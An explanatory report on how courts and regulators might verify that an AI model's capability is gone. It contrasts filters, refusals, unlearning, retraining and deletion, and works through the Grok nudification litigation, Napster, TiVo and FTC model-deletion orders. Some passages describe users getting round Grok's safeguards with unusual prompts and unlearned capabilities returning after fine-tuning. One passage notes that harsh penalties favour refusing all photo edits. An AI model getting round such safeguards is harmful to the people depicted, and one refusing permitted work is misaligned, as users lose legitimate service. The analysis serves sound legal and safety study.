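# How courts and regulators could verify that an AI model no longer has a capability

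## What an order to remove a capability demands

A court or regulator can order a company to remove a capability from its AI model. A capability is something people can get a model to do with reasonable effort, whether or not the model does it by default. It might be reciting song lyrics, imitating an illustrator, finding flaws in software, or undressing people in photographs, which was at issue in an injunction over xAI's chatbot Grok. Once the company reports that the capability is gone, a judge, a regulator or the person who complained has to decide whether to believe it. This is hard partly because engineers have several ways to make a capability seem to disappear, only some of which get rid of it, and partly because people use "remove" to mean at least four different results.

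### Weights, training and the layers around a model

A generative AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a request into text or an image. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to add a skill or to train a model to refuse certain requests.

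The public rarely uses a model on its own. Companies add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that inspect requests or outputs and block some of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical arrangement. A language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator, a monitor then checks the text and pictures going in, and the same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI can change any of these layers without changing the image model's weights.

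Changing the weights is harder, because a capability has no single location in them. Each output depends on many weights, and each weight affects many outputs. Training on an illustrator's drawings changes weights that the model also uses for faces, outlines and other people's watercolours. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts models with databases, where someone can find an entry and erase it.

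The English High Court reached a compatible conclusion in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, finding that the image model Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", according to PetaPixel's *Getty Images Mostly Loses its Legal Battle Against Stability AI* (2025). The judge called her findings "extremely limited in scope". Some models can still copy works without storing them as files. Bogen and colleagues note that models memorise part of their training data almost exactly.

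Removing a capability can work better when the developer has planned for it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a model's weights before training, let examples labelled as biology change only those weights, and then set them to zero. Their model had 254 million weights, tiny by commercial standards, and was trained on English Wikipedia. Its predictions on biology text got worse, while the rest of its knowledge stayed mostly intact. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens (word fragments) of fine-tuning text, compared with 13 million for a model treated with an ordinary unlearning method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to relocate hazardous knowledge in an existing model, if the model is partly made of "experts", sub-networks that it switches on selectively and that a developer can remove. Most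 models that come before a court will not have been prepared in these ways.

### Unlearning and exact retraining

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. Researchers measure success against exact retraining, in which the developer removes the material from the training data and repeats the training from the start. They often call this the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues keep the term in quotation marks because retraining is often prohibitively expensive and, as the illustrator's case below shows, does not settle what the new model can do. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a cheaper version, in which the developer splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete material, the developer then retrains only one of those models. This also has to be planned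 before training, and large models generally do better when their training data isn't divided.

Other methods try to approximate retraining. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) therefore defines success by probability. An exact method produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, and an approximate method comes within a stated margin of those probabilities. Nobody can feasibly compute that margin for a very large model, so researchers use indirect measures, such as how badly the altered model performs on the material it should have forgotten.

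The best-known approximate technique, gradient ascent, is training in reverse. The developer runs the model on the unwanted examples and adjusts the weights to make it perform worse on them. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classes gradient ascent among the methods that aim to eliminate knowledge, then reviews findings that many of these methods may only hide the knowledge.

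### An illustrator's case and four meanings of "remove"

Suppose a company trained an image model on a living illustrator's drawings, and users who type her name get pictures in her recognisable style. A court orders the company to remove the model's ability to imitate her.

The case is hypothetical, and the closest real one is undecided. Artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and in September 2026 the judge moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). An illustrator might also struggle to win such an order under copyright law, which protects particular works but not ideas. The example assumes that she won it anyway, or that the company agreed to it in a settlement.

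The order could mean any of these:

1. The product no longer gives the output. Users who ask for her style don't get it.
2. The model declines to give the output. It recognises the request and turns it down.
3. Nobody can recover the capability from the weights for less than a stated cost.
4. The influence of certain training data is gone. The weights are as they would have been if the company had never used her drawings.

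A company can achieve one of these and miss another. For example, it might install a safety classifier that recognises her style and blocks every finished picture that shows it. Users no longer get the output, but the model still draws the pictures, and anyone who runs the weights without the classifier will see them. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to illustrate another problem with filters, which is that a filter must have learned what he looks like in order to block him. The system as a whole therefore probably retains that information even if the image model no longer does.

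Refusals leave the ability in place too. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, it acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that the model could produce images resembling some artists' work if a prompt contained their names. It added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. Refusals also don't block every forbidden output. OpenAI replayed thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get forbidden images of many kinds. The system avoided a forbidden result in 95.5% of cases with filters alone and in 97.1% with refusals added, but the share of permissible requests it fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%.

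If the company retrains from scratch without her drawings, their influence is gone, but the model may still imitate her. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs with Mickey in them, and the model draws a recognisable Mickey on request. The illustrator would face the same difficulty. She can hand over samples of her work, but, as Liu observes of artists generally, she cannot collect all of her work on the internet and every adaptation of it.

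A model can learn an artist's style even if its original training included almost no art. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image model on about nine million photographs after filtering out nearly all the paintings and drawings. They then fine-tuned it on works by 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. They compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images they estimated were about one-third art. When Stable Diffusion was prompted with only the artist's name, 76.2% of participants thought the photograph-trained model matched the style better. If an order about a model's weights requires that nobody can ever get the style out by any means, probably no capable image model can comply, including one whose developers never saw the illustrator's work. The order therefore needs to state how much effort recovering the style must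 take.

The weights can also pass the test while the order fails in some other sense. A user might upload three of the artist's drawings and ask for a fourth, and a good image model may be able to work from those. (Researchers call it "ununlearning" when forgotten material comes back through the prompt.) Or the company might alter the model until nobody can get it to reproduce her style with reasonable effort, even though her drawings still helped it learn how hands and fabric look. If her complaint is that she never consented to the training, removing her style does not address it.

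Bogen and colleagues distinguish targeted removal, which takes the effect of chosen training data out of a model, from targeted suppression, which keeps chosen content out of its outputs through filters or further training. Their central argument is that neither substitutes for the other, so a court has to ask which one the relevant law requires. Marino and colleagues define unlearning more narrowly, as changes to the weights only, which excludes filters.

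That framework defines removal in terms of data, but an order about a capability needs a definition based on what people can still get out of the model. For such an order, removal means changing the model so that nobody can recover the capability from the weights for less than a stated cost. Suppression, which includes classifiers and refusals, stops the capability from showing in outputs while the weights may still hold it. Retraining without the illustrator's drawings may or may not achieve removal, so somebody has to test the new model.

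### The order and what the company has to prove

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A consent decree is a settlement between the parties that the court adopts as its own order and can enforce. If the company disobeys either one, the court can hold it in contempt, a formal finding of disobedience that allows penalties. A court may also appoint a monitor, an independent person or committee, to check compliance and report on it. If the order doesn't define "remove," a company could install a filter in good faith and still face contempt proceedings because the judge meant that the capability had to be removed from the model's weights.

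Whichever meaning the order has, the company must prove that it made the change, that the change is in the system the public uses, and that the change has lasted.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If the image company's engineers test a new set of weights in the laboratory, they learn whether the change worked on those weights. But the phone app and the version that business customers pay for may still run the old weights. A test of the public product in March is weak evidence about the product in June, since the company may have fine-tuned the model in between. Fine-tuning can bring a capability back even if nobody intends it to. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model had unlearned hazardous biology, but further training on unrelated, harmless material made it possible to recover the dangerous capability.

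### Why one success outweighs many failures

It is easier to prove that a product still has a capability than to prove that it doesn't. If one request from an investigator produces a picture in the illustrator's style, the product still makes such pictures, even if it blocked ten thousand other requests. If no request had succeeded, the ten thousand blocked ones would show only that those requests failed on that version of the product.

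Chance accounts for part of the gap. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images, and for the better of the two models, 1.09% of the prompts produced a forbidden image that the safeguards did not block. An outsider who drew 100 prompts at random from the same set would have about a one in three chance of seeing no failure. Drawing more prompts reduces that chance but does not test requests missing from the set, and OpenAI limits its findings to a fixed set of test prompts and the configurations it evaluated. A user may later find a description of the illustrator's style that leaves out her name, or someone with the weights may try a fine-tuning method that the testers had not tried.

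The single success counts only if the investigator shows that the picture is in the illustrator's manner, which people may dispute, and that she didn't supply that manner herself by uploading the illustrator's drawings. If the order concerns the weights, the investigator must also have spent less than the stated cost. Someone who fine-tunes the model at great expense on a large collection of the illustrator's work, and then produces pictures in that style, has mostly shown that image models can learn styles.

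## First view: test what the product does and penalise every failure

If one forbidden picture is stronger evidence than ten thousand refusals, a court can forbid the output, let anyone test the product for it, and make the company pay a penalty whenever someone finds it. Nobody has to prove that the capability is absent from the weights, and the judge doesn't need to know whether the company relies on filters, refusals, retraining or a mixture.

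The argument for this view is that the harm comes from what a model produces. In February 2026 three women told a Minnesota legislative committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of the women missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped to trace and notify the others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A filter that blocked the images would have spared her this, whatever the model's weights could do.

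Outsiders can also run the test without the company's help. On 14 January 2026 the social network X announced measures to stop its Grok account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. A company's own assessments can miss such risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

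A penalty puts the risk of error on the company, which knows the most about its safeguards. The company pays only if its filters fail, but they must keep working after every update for as long as the order stands. Because the penalty covers later failures, the court never has to certify that the capability is permanently gone.

### The Amsterdam case against xAI

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, brought the leading case in the Amsterdam District Court (*Interim Judgement*, 2026). It sued xAI, the developer of Grok, and two companies that run X. From about 29 December 2025, X users could ask Grok to edit photographs on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that within 11 days users had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to depict children.

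Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop. It heard nothing until 6 March, by which time it had sued. The companies' lawyers then wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They said xAI had strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children since about 4 January, and had strictly limited images of real people in revealing clothes worldwide since 20 January.

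The two sides met on 9 March, and Offlimits said that its tests could still produce both kinds of image. The lawyers replied the same day that they couldn't verify this and asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results. After the meeting, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing as slowly as possible, and Grok made it. On 11 March, Offlimits sent the companies examples of what it had generated, and the hearing took place the next day.

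The judge had doubts about the companies' account even before considering the video. The companies said that Grok could not generate child abuse material, but also argued that guaranteeing 100% compliance was technically impossible. They described the January measures as covering Grok inside X and the chatbot at grok.com, but apparently not the standalone app.

The video made things worse for them. They did not dispute that Grok had produced it without checking whether the man consented. The judge held, provisionally, that it infringed his privacy and his rights under the EU's data protection law, and that Grok plausibly still made it possible to undress people without their consent. It also undercut the certainty of the companies' denial. (The judge wrote that the denial and the video had the same date, although elsewhere the judgment dates the letter three days earlier.)

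Offlimits' evidence about children was weaker. It submitted images of a girl it said was about 14, including one in revealing clothing. The judge could not establish that she was a minor, because she was not a real person, and did not decide whether the picture was legal. It was enough that users could test the limits and that a picture's legality would depend on its context.

The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that the Grok feature inside X had refused them. The judge found that this did not dispel the doubt, and also held it against the companies that they had never tested prompts specifying a child's age.

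The rerun also deserves little weight for reasons the judge did not spell out. The companies had to know the prompts to repeat them, and a company that knows a prompt can block it without blocking a paraphrase. They reported a result for only one of the ways to access Grok. An image generator can also give different results when two people enter the same prompt.

The order rested on reasonable doubt (*gerede twijfel* in the Dutch text, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding*, 2026) about whether the defendants' measures worked. In a criminal trial, reasonable doubt protects the accused, but here it counted against the defendants because they were the ones claiming that the measures worked. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, reads the ruling in much the same way, as based on the companies' failure to show that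 the measures were effective. These were summary proceedings, which end in a quick, provisional ruling, and Offlimits had its judgment five weeks after applying. Finding that a company has broken an existing order usually requires firmer proof.

xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and that the court should not penalise it for what malicious users did, as the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. The judge replied that an injunction doesn't depend on who is liable for the images. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent them.

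### The order and what followed

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images using any function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. A second prohibition covers child pornography in the Netherlands. The companies behind X may not offer Grok on the platform while xAI is breaching either prohibition, except that for X Corp., the American company, this restriction applies only to breaches of the first.

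Each of the three defendants must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day that it fails to comply, up to €10 million each. A company in continuous breach would reach that limit in 100 days. The judge observed that the companies would owe nothing if they really made such images impossible, as they said they had. Because the money goes to Offlimits, the foundation has a reason to keep testing.

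Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how, which goes a little beyond testing outputs. xAI objected that it had already explained its measures. The judge found that explanation insufficient, but the order does not state what a sufficient one would contain. It might be a list of filters or a set of test results. Because the explanation goes to Offlimits rather than the court, the foundation has to decide whether an AI company's account of its own safeguards is adequate.

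The first prohibition depends on where the person in the photograph lives, and the user may be anywhere. Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI must withdraw the function worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where people live. Its lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Tech Policy Press the same. The judge did not say this, but it seems xAI could otherwise comply only by verifying the consent or identity of everyone in an uploaded picture. A test run only from Dutch accounts would be incomplete, because users elsewhere can also upload pictures of people the prohibition covers.

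Neither side appears to have announced an appeal or a claim for penalties, and xAI's written explanation does not appear to be public. This silence could reflect full compliance, a private dispute or a lack of close scrutiny.

In June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This doesn't establish a breach of the Dutch order, because the pictures may have been old and the people in them probably don't live in the Netherlands.

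The argument about who is responsible has continued elsewhere. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Later that month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). An EU ban on nudification tools, which use AI to undress people in pictures, took effect in the first week of December. The European Commission's investigation of X over Grok, which began in January, was still open then.

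### Minnesota puts a price on each image

Minnesota applied the same idea by statute. Its law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image or video to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belonged to that person. A company that lets users do this faces civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. Only one legislator voted against the law, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

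The threat of penalties led xAI to change its product before any court had imposed one. xAI says that it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions specific to the state, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from there rose by more than 10% (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). This is a little surprising, because in March its lawyers had said that strict safeguards were already in force worldwide. Either those safeguards still allowed some nudification, or the Minnesota law covers more than they did.

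xAI certainly thinks that the law covers too much. It told the court that the definition could catch shirtless men, harmless pictures in swimwear and an image of two American politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. If it is right, some of the extra moderation probably blocked pictures that few people would object to. A test that looks only for forbidden outputs can't detect this. A model that refuses every request to edit a photograph would pass perfectly, and the heavier the penalty, the more attractive that kind of safety becomes.

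Courts have not yet settled whether Minnesota may do this. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while xAI challenged it under the First Amendment. He found that the company had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide the free speech question. xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Minnesota could therefore enforce its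 law for only about two months, which is too short to show how per-image penalties would work.

The two schemes penalise failure very differently. xAI calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images would owe Minnesota $50 billion, according to TechSpot. Under the Dutch order, if Grok made the same number of forbidden images in one day, xAI would owe €100,000, the same as for one image. Its maximum Dutch liability is also small compared with the legal risks from Grok, which SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put at more than €460 million when it prepared to go public, according to Clubic. A company could rationally pay the Dutch penalty and carry on, while the Minnesota penalty could bankrupt a company whose filter worked nearly all the time. Penalising every failure therefore requires an amount somewhere in between, and neither case helps much in setting it.

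### Napster and the demand for zero

American courts faced a similar problem with Napster, a service that let people copy music from one another's computers. In March 2001 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ordered Napster to block songs that record companies had identified. For each song, the companies had to supply the artist, the title and the name of at least one file on the service. Napster first searched for those names, but people could rename their files. Although it blocked much of the music, the record companies still found songs on the service that they had identified.

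Patel supervised compliance through regular reports, hearings and her own technical adviser. At the start of July Napster took file-sharing offline to install a new filter that recognised recordings by their sound. Napster told the court that the filter could block 99.4% of the identified material, as Lawrence Lessig recounts in *Free Culture* (2004). Patel said that the standard was "to get it down to zero" and that file-sharing had to stay off until Napster satisfied her. An appeals court suspended her order a week later, but Napster never reopened the free service.

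In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order. It interpreted "zero" to mean that Napster had to do everything feasible to block songs, but only those that the record companies had properly listed. The court also rejected Napster's complaint about the technical adviser, because Patel had made the decisions herself.

At Napster's scale, a 0.6% failure rate meant a lot of music, since 6,000 of every million attempted forbidden transfers would succeed. But Lessig called the demand for perfection "a war on file-sharing technologies, not a war on copyright infringement", because there is no way to guarantee that everyone uses such technologies lawfully. xAI's lawyers made a similar point in Amsterdam, saying that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance.

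Napster's task was easier than xAI's in one important respect, because Napster had a list of songs. A tester could look for each song on it, and Napster could compare each file with a known recording. Nobody can give xAI a list of everyone living in the Netherlands and what each person has consented to, and there is no limit to the ways of asking for a picture. Feasible effort is therefore harder to define for an image generator, and a court that insists on zero failures may in practice be ordering the company to stop offering the whole function. The court may want that for undressing strangers, but it would do more harm in the illustrator's case, where the same function draws everything else.

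### TiVo and the redesigned recorder

EchoStar supplied satellite television receivers that could record programmes on a hard disk. In 2006 a jury found that some of them infringed a patent belonging to TiVo. The trial court ordered EchoStar to stop making and selling the infringing recorders, and to disable recording and playback in nearly all of those already in customers' homes. EchoStar instead sent the recorders new software that recorded in a different way, which it believed avoided the patent, and customers went on recording. The trial court held EchoStar in contempt of both parts of the order and imposed sanctions of about $90 million.

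In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a judge enforcing the ban on infringing products had to compare the old and new software on the features that mattered to the patent. If they were not significantly different, the judge then had to decide whether the new version still infringed. The trial court had not done this properly, so the appeals court sent that part of the case back. But it upheld the contempt finding on the instruction to disable recording, because the machines still recorded.

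EchoStar said it had understood that instruction to cover only recording that infringed the patent. The majority answered that EchoStar should have raised its objections when it appealed the original order, and that good faith is no defence to contempt. Five judges dissented in part, because they did not think the order should forbid recording by lawful means.

This is good evidence for testing what the product does. The instruction about function held up against a serious engineering effort to get round it. A customer with a remote control could have checked compliance with that instruction, while checking the one about how the product worked required experts again. But the dissenters were right that an order framed around function can forbid more than the law does. A company that receives such an order should dispute its scope at once, before spending a year on a redesign.

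### Testers find only what they try

Grok's safeguards failed on an unusual request, which asked for a slow undressing "with a trumpet mouth", a belt that could come undone and a close-up of the navel. A tester who tried only obvious requests might have got nothing but refusals and honestly reported that the safeguards worked. A longer list of obvious requests might not have exposed the failure either.

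Outsiders also see very little of what the product does. The Center for Countering Digital Hate based its estimate on images that Grok had posted publicly to X, but people who use the standalone app may show their results to nobody. xAI could presumably search its own records for failures, but it has little reason to publish what it learns, because in practice it will pay penalties only for failures that others discover.

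The lawyers' letter of 9 March points to another difficulty. If Offlimits hands over its prompts, xAI can block those and little else, but if Offlimits keeps them secret, xAI can fairly say that it cannot check the accusation or fix the fault. A court could let the claimant disclose some prompts and hold others back for a later test, but the Amsterdam order does not provide for this.

If the company relies on a filter, a mistake in an update can switch it off, and the product can immediately start producing the forbidden pictures again. Supporters of this view can fairly reply that the penalties would start immediately too. That works when the company runs the model on its own computers, but if someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere, penalising the company does not stop the copies.

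### Who can afford to test

Offlimits had lawyers and the support of the Dutch Victim Support Fund. The court awarded it €2,226.57 in costs, including €1,177 for its lawyers, which would not cover many hours of specialist work. Dutch law helps by letting a foundation sue on behalf of people it need not name. Unless such an organisation took up her cause, the hypothetical illustrator would have to keep prompting the model, save its output, prove that it was in her style and pay someone to argue about it, for years if necessary.

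Victims of nudification may not know where to start. More than half do not know who made the images, according to testimony the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited. Public enforcement shifts the expense to the state, which is a good reason to prefer it, but the state must then decide which products to test and how often.

Testing can also put the tester at legal risk. MPR News reported that xAI has begun to sue users who it alleges evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. An investigator testing these blocks also has to try to evade them. A court would probably recognise the difference in motive, but a cautious university or small charity might not want to rely on that. A judge could remove the worry by authorising named people to test the product under stated conditions.

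### When the test itself is a crime

The companies told the Amsterdam court that they had not tested whether prompts specifying underage ages would produce images of child abuse, because the law forbids such tests. The judge treated this as inconsistent with their claim that no prompt could generate such images.

The judge's criticism was fair because nobody had made the companies claim that it was impossible. They could have said that they had tested everything the law allowed, described the filters and admitted what remained unknown. But they could not lawfully run the test whose absence counted against them, and it remains unclear how any company could supply the missing evidence.

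Offlimits faced the same restriction. Its pictures of the girl were ambiguous enough that the judge left their legality open, so they proved little about the second prohibition. A picture that plainly proved a breach would generally have been a crime to make or possess, so for this prohibition the view loses its great advantage, that anyone can run the test.

A company can still run some indirect checks. For example, it can disconnect the image generator, send forbidden requests to the input filter, and count how many the filter stops. The company would learn nothing about innocent-looking requests that lead to illegal pictures, or about what the model would draw if the filter failed.

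The British government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025, in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test, without committing an offence, whether models can generate such images. Only authorised bodies could then produce the decisive evidence, so a court would have to rely on their reports, and a claimant like Offlimits could not repeat the test to check them.

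## Second view: only deleting or retraining the model proves removal

If a company destroys a model's weights, there is no model left to test. The company doesn't need a secret list of test prompts, an expert to explain what a 1% failure rate means, or legal permission to generate forbidden pictures. If it wants to keep selling a product, it can train a new model from scratch without the offending material. Either way, the court looks at what the company did and can ignore the model's test scores.

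People who hold this view distrust any other method because it leaves the old weights in place, and a court can't see what those weights contain. Updates and fine-tuning can bring a suppressed capability back unless the company has deleted the model.

Deleting only the training data would not be enough. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) largely criticizes how regulators use model deletion, but he explains why they turned to it. After a company erases the original data, its model still makes inferences from that data and can sometimes recite it. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. Companies also usually take data to build something with it, so a company that keeps the model may keep most of what it wanted.

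### The FTC's orders

Most of the legal record comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that has ordered companies to delete models since 2019. In its orders, the FTC identifies the models by the data used to develop them rather than by what they can do.

The first was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used a personality-survey app to collect Facebook data from about 250,000 people and at least 50 million of their friends. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, gave the company ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that originated from it, even in part. Within 30 days of that date, the company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data, which was sensible because deleting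 its own copy would not remove theirs.

By then the company had been bankrupt for 18 months, and it never answered the FTC's complaint. Certification had also already failed once. In December 2015, after press reports about the data, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete it. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections certified that they had. The certificates may have been true of the people who signed them, but Commissioner Noah Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, found that other people or organisations still held the data or models based on it.

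In this case an outside regulator did check. The British data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, some of it seized under warrant. It found data in various places, including Gmail accounts, and evidence that people had shared it with staff at two universities. It could not always tell whether the data came from Kogan's app, and several of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. The ICO made sure that data, models and derivatives were destroyed "where necessary", but it told the other holders it had contacted to certify their own deletion. The result therefore depended partly on certificates, even though the ICO called the investigation one of the largest and most complex by any data protection authority.

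Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with those users' biometric information, and to swear that it had done so. The FTC could also demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers.

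A year later the company, by then called Paravision, filed a sworn compliance report. In its only sentence on complying with the deletion requirements, the company said it had sent the FTC its written confirmations on time. It attached more than 30 forms in which individuals acknowledged receiving a copy of the order. The report mentions no inspection by the FTC or anyone else. The FTC may have inspected without announcing it, but it had not required Paravision to let an independent expert check.

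The next order, in March 2022, was against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children and teenagers. The companies had 90 days to delete any models built with children's data collected through the app and to provide a sworn statement, according to the law firm Wiley's newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any models on the data, and nobody had identified one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) pointed out. A sworn statement that no such model remained would not show whether the companies had destroyed one or never had one.

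In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as criminals. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used with the system, according to the HIPAA Journal. It also had to delete any models derived from them and ask third parties that had received the pictures to do the same. As proof, it had to give the FTC written confirmation of the deletion, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*. The FTC says that Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance with the whole order every year, and that independent assessors had to examine its information security programme. The FTC therefore required outside assessment of Rite Aid's security but relied on the company's word for deletion.

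Wilf-Townsend lists further orders up to January 2025, with similar language. For Ring, a maker of home security cameras, the FTC excused deletion that was "technically infeasible", an exception that could become very large if companies can decide for themselves what is feasible. The FTC also doesn't always require companies to delete models. Its 2023 order over Amazon's Alexa let the company keep voice models already trained on children's recordings, and barred it only from using deleted recordings for future models.

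Apart from the ICO's work, there seems to be no public account of anyone outside these companies confirming that a model was gone. The sworn statements still have some value, because an executive who lies in one risks prosecution. That should deter a company from quietly running a model it claims to have destroyed. The statements offer much less protection against copies the executive doesn't know about, such as one on a former employee's laptop, because leaving those out isn't perjury.

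### Files and models in the Anthropic settlement

The best-known agreement on destruction in an AI copyright case did not require the developer to delete or retrain any model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Under the $1.5 billion settlement that followed, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and copies made from them, and to certify that it had done so. Even if accurate, that certificate does not show whether Claude can recite any of the books.

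The New York Times has asked the court in its suit against OpenAI to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. It relies on a section of the Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had yet ruled on model deletion, and the FTC had never had to defend its power to order it.

### Is deletion out of proportion?

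Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. If any fraction of the training data was unlawful, the company must delete the whole model, even if that fraction contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. FTC officials have called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", after the older remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. But disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and the amount has to be proportionate, while the FTC's wording requires neither.

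He thinks the FTC's own uses of deletion have been plausibly reasonable. He is more worried about private litigants, who have less reason to hold back, and about very large models. He cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million, both now old models. A claimant with a small grievance could threaten to destroy an asset that expensive, and the company might pay a great deal to avoid the risk.

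His solution draws on equity, the body of principles that courts use to fit orders to the circumstances. A court should consider how culpable the company was, including what it knew about the data. It should compare the hardship that deleting the model would cause the company and third parties with the harm that keeping it would cause the claimant. It should also consider whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

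In the hypothetical illustrator's case, these factors mostly favour the company. Her drawings might be a few hundred out of hundreds of millions of training images, and deletion would take the model away from everyone who uses it for something else. Unless the company knew it had no right to take her work, a court would probably look for a narrower remedy, such as unlearning her style. But then the court would have to decide whether unlearning works, which deletion was supposed to make unnecessary. The test makes the remedy fairer, but it also means that deletion, the simplest proof of removal, will seldom be available for the most valuable models.

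Defenders of deletion reply that its severity is useful. The former FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and two colleagues argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from algorithms built with that data, and that others considering the same thing should learn from the orders that it was "Not worth it". Her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra had objected in 2019 when the FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube, because the fine did not reverse the value that the data had added to YouTube's algorithm. Deletion also spares the regulator from setting a sum, which is a real advantage because the Dutch and Minnesotan penalties for Grok were so far apart.

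These are good arguments where a company built its model mostly on data it had no right to use. They are less persuasive for a general model if only a small part of its training data was used unlawfully. Deterrence is a reason to order deletion, but it doesn't help anyone check whether the deletion happened.

### From unlawful data to harmful use

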